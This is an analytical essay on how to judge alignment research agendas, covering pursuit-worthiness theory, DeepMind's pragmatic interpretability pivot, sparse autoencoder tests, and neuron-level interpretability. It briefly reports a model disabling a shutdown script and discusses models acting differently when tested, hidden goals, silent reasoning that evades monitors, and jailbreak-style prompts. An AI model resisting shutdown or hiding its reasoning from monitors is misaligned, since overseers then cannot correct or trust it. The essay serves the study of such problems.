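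They also look for signs of how much effort, mainly mental, an idea would take to pursue. An idea takes less effort if it is mathematically simple, if it fits with established science so that researchers can borrow results, if it resembles something they already know how to handle, and if it suggests what to do next. Some qualities, such as simplicity, therefore count twice, because a simple theory may be more valuable once it exists and is also easier to develop.

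Duerr and Fischer don't think all this can be added up by a formula. They want a competent and impartial judge to work out how much weight each quality deserves and then test the weights against past theories she regards as outstanding. If her weights would have made her reject general relativity, she should probably revise them. She should also check them against her broader views about what science is for. Duerr and Fischer accept that two judges who do this conscientiously can still disagree, but they expect most judges to reach fairly similar judgments, because most will choose the same outstanding theories.

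That expectation is reasonable in physics, but much less so in alignment, where people do not agree on any comparable successes. One judge might count training models on human ratings as a success, because it made chatbots usable, and test her weights against it. Another might regard the same method as a distraction from the real problem, so the two could reach very different conclusions even if both were careful.

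Behind the list of virtues is a simpler idea, which Duerr and Fischer take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He observed that hypotheses arrive in a flood, while testing each of them is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Choosing what to work on is therefore an economic problem. One has to estimate how likely a project is to succeed, how valuable success would be and how much the attempt would cost. If two projects cost the same, the one with the larger expected gain is better. If they offer the same expected gain, the cheaper one is better. Usually they differ in both, and the natural way to compare them is to calculate

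(chance of success × value of success) ÷ cost.

The result is the expected benefit for each unit of effort. This is a sensible thing to maximise for a funder who can move researchers from one project to another. But Šešelja and colleagues note that the project that looks best by itself may use up the whole budget, when two slightly less promising projects would together have been a better use of the money. They also point out that when two ideas do well by different criteria, and nobody can say which criterion matters more, there may be no correct ranking. Anyone who puts a single number on "value" assumes that the criteria have already been weighed against each other.

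### An invented example

Suppose there are two agendas, with figures made up for illustration. Agenda A is a modest improvement to an existing method. It has a 60% chance of producing 2 units of benefit and takes 10 researcher-years, so its expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 ÷ 10, or 0.12 units per researcher-year. Agenda B is a long shot that would solve a much larger problem. It has a 5% chance of producing 60 units and takes 20 researcher-years, so its expected benefit is 0.05 × 60 ÷ 20, or 0.15 units per researcher-year, which makes it the better choice.

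But hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 3% chance, and at 3% the figure for B falls to 0.09, which makes A the better choice. Two people who agreed about everything else could reach opposite conclusions because of a difference neither could defend. If the rule offered nothing more, Kuhn's claim that such choices rest on faith would seem about right for long shots.

The calculation so far assumes that the funder must pay for all of B or none of it. Suppose instead that B's first 4 researcher-years are a pilot, and that the funder pays for the other 16 only if the pilot shows good signs. The pilot shows good signs 90% of the time if B is going to succeed and 20% of the time if B is going to fail.

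Of 1,000 agendas just like B, each with a 5% chance of success, 50 would succeed if completed. The pilot shows good signs for 45 of these and for 190 of the 950 that would fail, so 235 continue. The pilots take 4,000 researcher-years and the continuations 3,760, for a total of 7,760. The 45 successes bring 2,700 units of benefit, or about 0.35 units per researcher-year, more than twice B's figure without the pilot.

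At a 3% chance, only 30 of the 1,000 would succeed. The pilot picks out 27 of them along with 194 failures, and the same arithmetic gives about 0.21. B is now clearly better than A at either estimate, so the two people no longer need to settle their disagreement. B stays ahead until its chance of success falls to about 1.6%.

The pilot has this effect because good signs are more likely when B is going to succeed. If they appeared half the time whether or not B was going to succeed, the pilot would take 4 researcher-years and provide no information. The funder would abandon B in half the cases where it would have succeeded, and at 5% the yield would be 0.125, less than from committing to B at the start.

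| Expected benefit per researcher-year (invented figures) | If B's chance is 5% | If B's chance is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda A | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Agenda B, full commitment | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Agenda B with an informative pilot | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Agenda B with an uninformative pilot | 0.125 | 0.075 |

So people who disagree about an agenda that is unlikely to succeed would often do better to look for an early result that would differ depending on whether the agenda works than to keep refining the odds. Finding such a result is probably easier than forecasting success. Duerr and Fischer mention an extreme case from physics. Before 2012, physicists did not know whether the Higgs boson existed, but they could argue that the planned collision experiments would be highly informative whether they found the particle or excluded it.

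The same reasoning suggests how to design a good pilot for an alignment agenda. A researcher with a new method for reverse-engineering neural networks could try it on a small network she already understands. If the method fails even there, that is strong evidence against it. If it succeeds, the value of the result depends on how many useless methods would also have succeeded. When nearly any method would pass the test, passing is little evidence that the method works, even if the result looks impressive in a paper.

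The example favors the rule, and its figures of 90% and 20% are also guesses. If the pilot showed good signs in 60% of the cases where B would fail, instead of 20%, B's yield at a 3% chance would drop just below A's, and the earlier disagreement would return. The pilot helps only if people can judge its reliability better than they can judge B's chances. How well people can judge either is an empirical question.

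The other difficulty is the value of 60 assigned to success in B. People who want to prevent an AI takeover may put it that high, while people who want dependable products may put it at 5. For the second group, B yields about 0.03 even with the informative pilot and a 5% chance, far below A. No early result will settle this disagreement, because the two groups disagree about how much success would be worth, not how likely it is.

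### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, thought that no one could use criteria of this sort to decide when to give up on a programme. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he starts from Lakatos's own point that it would be foolish to condemn a theory as soon as something goes wrong. Lakatos therefore gives a theory time to show its strengths and judges it only with hindsight. Feyerabend asks how much time it should get, since a programme that looks as if it is degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance. Lakatos admitted that degenerating programmes can make a comeback.

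Without a time limit, the standard forbids nothing, because a scientist can always say that her programme will recover. As Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" But a time limit will sometimes end a programme that was about to succeed, which is the complaint that led Lakatos to reject hasty judgement.

This objection to Lakatos seems to deserve its fame, at least if he meant to say when scientists should give up. It carries over easily to alignment, where someone can answer any disappointing result by saying, often correctly, that the method needs a larger model or another two years. Feyerabend advised scientists to hold on to ideas in spite of difficulties and to keep inventing alternatives, but this is not much help to a funder who can pay only one more salary.

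The economic rule gives a partial answer, because its reason for stopping is different. Suppose the invented agenda B had a 5% chance of success before a pilot showed bad signs. Of the 1,000 imagined agendas, 765 are in this position, and only 5 of them would ever succeed. Finishing one would take another 16 researcher-years and yield about 0.02 units per researcher-year on average, while the same people could produce 0.12 by working on A. The funder can stop for that reason without claiming that B is mistaken, and she can return to it if someone finds a cheaper way to continue.

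This does not save the 5 late bloomers, which the rule stops even though they would have succeeded, but it does let us estimate the benefit lost. Together they would have brought 300 units, whereas stopping all 765 agendas frees 12,240 researcher-years, enough to produce nearly 1,470 units if there is that much work like A to do. Feyerabend was right that any deadline will destroy something good, but it doesn't follow that every deadline is arbitrary, since some destroy far more than others. The gradually rising demands of Šešelja and Straßer also soften the problem, because supporters have to show a little more each year and never face a single deadline.

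### When the research changes the standard

A deeper objection also comes from Feyerabend, which the philosopher Jamie Shaw developed in 2022. *What Should We Do in Science?*, a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes Shaw's argument and tries to answer it. Shaw lists seven proposed criteria, including those of Whitt, Peirce, and Šešelja and Straßer. He observes that philosophers tend to define them in terms of theories that scientists already accept, by asking whether an idea handles the known problems, connects with established results or explains what people now think needs explaining.

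Some of the best ideas would have failed a test of fit with accepted knowledge. Galileo's physics, for example, did not fit the accepted knowledge of its day in any meaningful sense. A more serious problem is that research can change the knowledge used to judge it. If an idea succeeds, it may show that the accepted theory was wrong, or that the supposed problem was never a problem. The proper standard would then be the knowledge available after the work is finished. Shaw concludes, on Feyerabend's behalf, that "we can only determine that research is pursuitworthy in retrospect".

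This could happen in interpretability. A committee might turn down a proposal because it does not address features, which most of the field is trying to find. But the project might have shown that networks do not contain features in the intended sense, and that researchers should look for something else. By applying its standard correctly, the committee would have rejected the one project that could have shown the standard was wrong.

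A pilot does not entirely avoid this problem, because somebody has to decide beforehand which signs are good. If the agenda would eventually change people's minds about which signs are good, the pilot may be measuring the wrong thing, and no calculation with the old figures will show that.

One reply in *What Should We Do in Science?* is that the argument depends on science changing radically, which may happen in some areas and not in others, so one can work out what each possibility would imply. A second, stronger reply is that people can know useful things about future research without knowing its results. Nobody can say whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but governments pay for expensive experiments because they expect them to help answer the question. This reply supports using pilots wherever people can agree on the question, but it doesn't help when an agenda would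 replace the question itself.

Shaw argues that in certain contexts people can predict the course of research with some success, and that criteria may still make science more efficient there. On this view, one should first ask how likely the work is to disturb the standards used to judge it, and then decide how strictly to apply those standards.

Alignment has agendas of both kinds. Improving a steering technique so that it works on the next model is fairly predictable work. People know what would count as an improvement, so a funder could fairly safely compare two such proposals by their expected benefit and cost. Agent foundations is almost the opposite, because its researchers are still looking for the right concepts. A reviewer who marks down their proposal because it doesn't fit present concepts may be penalising it for trying to find better ones. She can still ask for evidence of progress,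 such as a definition that rules something out or a proof that settles a question its authors hadn't already answered, but she should be less confident in her verdict than she would be about a steering proposal.

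## The view that measurable results on today's models should decide

People who distrust estimates of an agenda's promise can give more weight to what its methods achieve on existing models. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, came to this view after years of work on a more ambitious agenda. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks because it was disappointed with the progress, and it invited researchers with similar aims to do the same. A day later, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued for the change largely through case studies that had influenced him.

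The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will arrive in two to five years. But it would want frequent feedback even if it had twenty years, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and researchers move faster when they can check each step.

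### From a distant goal to a test someone can run

The team recommends starting a project with a theory of change, from which the researchers pick an intermediate goal, or "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Since nobody can work on future models, the researchers then look for a proxy task on present ones. They check the proxy by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal, and if it would not, they look for another.

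Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang carried out a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. As a proxy, they used data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They could not change the data, but they had to stop the model from learning the cue. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by finding the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removing them during training. The task had a clear criterion for success, so they could tell when an attractive idea had failed.

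Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A researcher who thinks she understands some behaviour can test this by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop it. The team requires only that the prediction not be stated entirely in interpretability terms. A plausible label for a component is weak evidence for an explanation, and showing that changing the component alters what the model does is better evidence.

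### Simple methods and short deadlines

The team advises researchers to try the easiest methods first, including prompting and reading the reasoning that a model writes out. Its main example concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes appeared to resist shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems one at a time, and it learned that asking for the next problem would cause it to be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, which looked like a drive for self-preservation.

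The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two incompatible instructions to follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using any specialised tools for examining the network's internals. If they had started with those tools, they would probably have taken much longer to reach the same answer.

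Researchers may also explore without a proxy task, but only for a period fixed beforehand. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. While exploring, its members follow their curiosity and stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end of the period they look for a task that would confirm their findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they find none, they may extend the period once.

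Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin found their task in this way, after exploring how a model trained to reason differs from the original model it was made from. The two models chose different words mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model could continue such a sentence fairly well if given its opening, which suggested that training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. The researchers tested this by having the original model write and using the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

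Nanda and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not very helpful during the research. One project under Lindsey's guidance began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is, and went on for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, which led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening it makes a model harder to manipulate. The two-week limit that Nanda's team sets for itself might well have ended the project before then. Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's team can work with looser rules than most researchers because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance.

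That reply is reasonable, but it makes the deadline a rule only for particular circumstances. The deadline also applies to individual projects, and an agenda can supply dozens of them, so somebody still has to decide how many projects must disappoint before they count against the agenda. The team's best evidence on this comes from a method it worked on for much of 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

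Suppose a layer of a network has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: dogs, contracts and France. It can assign each concept a direction, which is a pair of activity levels, one for each neuron. Dogs could be (1, 0), contracts (−0.5, 0.87) and France (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody can tell what it represents by studying it alone. But if the concepts rarely occur together, later layers can still detect which one is present. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and for several years most of them thought it was the main reason neurons are hard to interpret.

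A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo it. It takes the layer's activity, a list of numbers *x*, and computes a longer list of feature strengths *f*, from which it tries to rebuild the original:

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Bf* + *b*

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are numbers set by training, which tries to make this quantity small:

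‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term grows when the copy *x̂* differs from the original. The second grows when many features are active, and λ sets its weight. The sum is usually smallest when the autoencoder represents each input with a few features. In the example with three features, a well-trained autoencoder should represent (−0.5, 0.87) as "contracts" at a strength of about 1 and leave the other two at zero. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance; they label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

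In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used such a network to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which responded to things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

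If the method worked as well on large models, researchers could perhaps list the concepts a model was using and look for deception among them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 of creating something like a "highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people were working on this family of methods that year.

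### Better scores that taught little

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. It made progress on the usual measure, how faithfully an autoencoder copies a layer's activity for a given number of active features. The method also still worked on very large models. But looking back, the team did not think it had learned much from its first six months of work about whether the method could do what it hoped.

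Nobody knew how to interpret the score, because a perfect copy was unrealistic and no one could say how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The score can also mislead. Suppose that 99% of the variation in a layer's activity concerns grammar and topic, and 1% concerns whether the user means harm. An autoencoder that captures the first part and drops the second scores 99%. Another that captures only 97%, but includes the part about harm, scores lower and is far more useful to someone who wants to detect harmful requests.

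Reconstruction scores were therefore like the uninformative pilot in the earlier example of agenda B, because they could rise whether or not the method was going to work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* later described the same problem in newer designs, which had improved reconstruction without a matching improvement on the tasks people cared about.

### Tests against simpler methods

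Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more informative test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. The established tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activity, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to rely on accidental patterns. They tested it on prompts that used tricks absent from the training examples.

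The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe using a single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about twenty features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity also generalised worse than one trained on the original, so the copy had lost information that mattered for this task. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on the method lower priority.

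A result on one task could be down to chance, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) covered 113 classification datasets. It tested them under conditions that ought to favour sparse autoencoders: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The paper compared a toolkit of ordinary probes with one that also included autoencoder probes, choosing the best method from each toolkit for every dataset. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to the toolkit brought no consistent improvement.

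Their account of how they reached this result is almost as useful as the result. They had wanted autoencoders to win, and they write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare against. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of the DeepMind work, but it covers a much wider range of tasks.

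AxBench, an early 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested both steering and detection on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and an answer that failed completely on any of the three scored zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other existing method, and fine-tuning came second. One of the best detection methods subtracted the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

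These results are hard to attribute to bad luck, but they cover only cases where the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it. A defender of autoencoders can reply that the method is for finding concepts nobody has thought of, and that it may describe the model's own concepts correctly even if a tester needs different ones.

### Where the method helped

Nanda and colleagues largely accept this reply. They still consider sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover unexpected things. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, for example, were studying why models make up facts when they came across features that seemed to show whether the model could recall facts about a given person or thing. Strengthening such a feature could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or refuse a question it could easily answer. Autoencoders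 have also helped researchers uncover a model's hidden goal and notice that a model was planning ahead.

Kantamneni and Engels list other successes, including removing bias from a classifier and, when labelled data was scarce, better controlling whether a model wrote a certain kind of code. But each of those studies examined one example in detail, and the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour. Some successes looked smaller after better comparisons. Deleting gendered words from the text did well on the bias task, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in the hidden-goal exercise.

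So the team lowered the method's priority without calling it useless. It judged that autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the whole field's effort on them. This judgement about how to allocate researchers would have been hard to make from reconstruction scores.

### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that this outcome was foreseeable. In a 2025 essay, which Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* summarises, he wrote that mechanistic interpretability had not fulfilled its central promise, and that it may be a mistake to study large models like machines whose wires one can trace. His main reason is that these models are so complex that a description short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out most of what they do.

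This argument gave people a reason to doubt that anyone would achieve a complete account, and the DeepMind team came to doubt it too. The argument is less convincing as a forecast of the 2025 tests, because complexity in general does not imply that twenty features will detect harmful intent less well than a linear probe, which also reads a model's internal activity.

A member of the team gave a more specific warning in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, which examined the idea that a large enough network has one dedicated element for each property of its input. According to the essay, strong versions of this idea are probably false and weaker ones probably true. Some of the trouble was therefore foreseeable, but the method could still have been quite useful, and only a test against a linear probe showed how useful it was.

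### What the team concedes

A proxy task can mislead, just as a reconstruction score can. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get full marks on a benchmark and miss every careful deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the team's approach, considers this the approach's main risk, since the harder people optimize for a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal.

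As a remedy, the team wants researchers to keep attacking their own proxies, test on different data, and replace a proxy when it no longer tracks the goal. This helps only if they can tell when that happens. The team admits that even the best available proxies for some problems are very limited, and it would usually wait for more capable models before studying those problems. Waiting is reasonable if there will be enough time to study them once such models exist, but someone who expects a problem to appear suddenly would want the research done earlier.

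Nanda and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out the success of more ambitious work, given time and investment. They want some of it to continue as one bet among several, but they think the next researcher who has to choose will probably do more good with a proxy task. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, where he said he thought the most ambitious version of the agenda was probably dead. The two positions are compatible, because work that is unlikely to succeed can still deserve a few people's time.

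However, those who hold this view insist that people should also judge the ambitious work by its results on tasks. Supporters of that work find this demand the hardest to accept.

### Does the metric crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field cannot judge its work both by how well it understands models and by how well it changes their behaviour, because the standard that yields numbers will displace the other. The essay's example is a group of methods that use one model to translate another's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Researchers cannot trace which part of the activity led to a sentence, and the translator may make up the thoughts they are trying to monitor. Such methods may raise a score without giving anyone an explanation they can check. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo made the related complaint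 that the most important breakthroughs hardly ever have a theory of change beforehand.

The objection applies more to careless use of the approach than to the approach itself. If a translator makes things up, researchers can build a task that exposes it, for example by planting a known fact in the model and checking whether the translation reports it. But people choose tasks partly because they are easy to score, and a team under pressure may settle for detecting a bad behaviour when it had meant to find the cause. If most teams do that, fewer people will be left to notice when the field's shared assumptions are wrong. In the autumn of 2026 a researcher argued that the assumption that had led people to build sparse autoencoders was wrong.

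### Goodfire's case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped assemble the best-known evidence that neurons are tangled. One neuron in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata now thinks he misread both findings, as he explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He says that the first neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, and that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit like the one he and Olah thought they had found.

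InceptionV1's last layer had looked hopeless, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and says weak tools made the problem look worse. When he trained versions with later design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The result held across networks that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as the theory of superposition would suggest.

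He reports similar findings for language models. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

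How many jobs a neuron has depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons develop new uses from old ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of that process might call the neuron's jobs unrelated. But an imaginative person can connect almost any two things, and Cammarata warns that his percentages change with the thresholds he sets. The right question, which comes from Lakatos, is whether researchers can predict which new use a neuron will acquire next.

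*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays the first expert reactions, which MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. He does defend the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, partly on the ground that people designed and built neural networks, and he co-authored AxBench. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that combinations of neurons may matter more than he knows.

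These reactions came before most of the data. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model. This increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron has most of its influence on the relatively rare occasions when it is strongly active.

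They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

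The 73% figure is more impressive than the 95%. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rule out most passages. To replace a neuron's activity, the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires from word to word. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. Much of the earlier work had looked only at what makes a neuron fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for both the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found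 that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

This is now a serious case that neurons are easier to read than most researchers believed in 2023, but a weaker case that reading them will make AI safer. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people took up this kind of research to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary text may leave out a rare use that matters in such a situation. These models are also all open, unlike the most capable ones. Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already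 Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

The Goodfire results partly meet the DeepMind team's standards. Unlike the reconstruction scores, they include predictions that could have failed. But nearly all the predictions are about neurons, and the team asks for evidence that doesn't depend on the field's own concepts. The team's earlier question about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9% increase in loss: how small would it have to be, and for what purpose? Investors and rivals have shown interest despite these limits. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire.

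### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after Shone and Dunlap's post, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long led the effort to understand networks completely, was turning towards nearer-term safety work. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It was having more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already based some monitors of its deployed models on tools of that kind, although the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

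Besides the need to investigate misbehaviour, Lindsey gives a reason that complicates the DeepMind team's advice. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Nanda and colleagues solved the shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini wrote. The same simple method might find nothing on a model that does more of its thinking silently, and researchers would need tools for examining the model's internals. So even a sound result about which method works best may not hold for long.

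The two largest companies in this line of research have therefore both moved towards nearer-term work, a year apart. This is weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability than it may seem. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what Anthropic urgently needs, and moving researchers to urgent work doesn't show that their earlier research was failing. The team also continues to study how models think and how they generalise from training, at levels of description other than single components.

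### False promise, bad measurement or early verdict

The clearest fault in the sparse autoencoder episode was measurement. For months, able researchers improved a metric that could not show whether they were succeeding. The test that eventually showed this needed only a linear probe and a set of labelled prompts, and they could have run a version of it in 2024. This part of the DeepMind team's argument seems right, whatever one thinks about the long-term future of interpretability. Researchers have also begun looking for better measures of the features themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model.

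But better measurement would only have brought the same bad news sooner. Part of what people hoped for was false, at least for the autoencoders of 2025, which did not generally beat simple methods when researchers knew what they were looking for. This result held across several groups of tasks. The discovery that autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in untrained networks added to the doubts. The hope that they would reveal things nobody had thought to look for has held up better, but it has had fewer rigorous tests.

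The verdict still looks right as a decision to put fewer people on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's results do not strengthen the case for the method. If Cammarata is right, the tangle it was meant to undo was mostly not there, and researchers would have done better to study the network directly. The verdict was less well supported as a judgement on reverse engineering, because the tests of 2025 measured only one way of doing it, and a new approach that looks more promising appeared within a year. Cammarata found that approach by spending many months looking at neurons, with no proxy task that would have satisfied a two-week review.

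That doesn't make his approach a success by the standard that autoencoders failed. Researchers could now repeat the harmful-intent test with a probe that uses a few well-described neurons, and compare it with an ordinary probe on tricks that neither was trained on. They could also ask two groups to find a model's hidden goal, letting only one use the neuron descriptions and the other use any simpler method. Sparse autoencoders also scored very well on interpretability in 2023, and comparisons like these showed that those scores were a poor guide to how useful they would be.

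## The view that deep understanding deserves support before it pays off

The DeepMind team's change of course drew objections from researchers who think the field is giving up on deep understanding too early. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that asking for a theory of change and results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton could hardly have predicted how his theory of mechanics would change the world, especially before he had developed it. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton considering only plans he expected to work within ten years.

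### Curiosity and incremental progress

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people do think what Ngo called "marginalist" work can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of progress happens this way, so anyone who believes such work can succeed should generally prefer it.

Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" had been a poor word, because it covered two things he dislikes for different reasons. Some researchers no longer try to make models more aligned, and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians. Others do try, but as engineers. Ngo wants more people to work on alignment as scientists. He says such work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that people will know in advance that it will keep a system safe if it succeeds. He does not claim that everyone will die without a theory of intelligence. He thinks engineering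 might reduce the risk, but only with some luck, and that it can also easily do harm. Shah kept his view and added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

Both men could be right about history. Most progress in physics after Newton was incremental, but it took place within a framework Newton supplied. The dispute is therefore about whether alignment already has ideas good enough to improve step by step. Ngo's examples can't settle that because, like Kuhn's, they are all successes by people who had no deadline.

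Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning rose when the field set that goal aside to improve its scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

Ngo returned to the subject in *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the field. In the discussion of it, a sceptic suggested that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo replied that people would have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. The greatest theories are so simple that hardly anyone could have imagined them, so a subject may look messy only because nobody understands it yet. This is a good reason not to rule out a theory of intelligence, but it isn't evidence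 that one exists, and Ngo allows that some fields have stayed messy. A contributor to agent foundations, credited in a well-known paper for an early result, was less hopeful about the field's usefulness, calling it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems that companies are building now.

### The hardest part of the problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on agent foundations, argues in an essay reviewing the field's plans one by one that almost all of them avoid the hardest part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people were clever enough they invented birth control.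 Much of what people can do now also comes from culture and textbooks, which selection on genes had little chance to correct.

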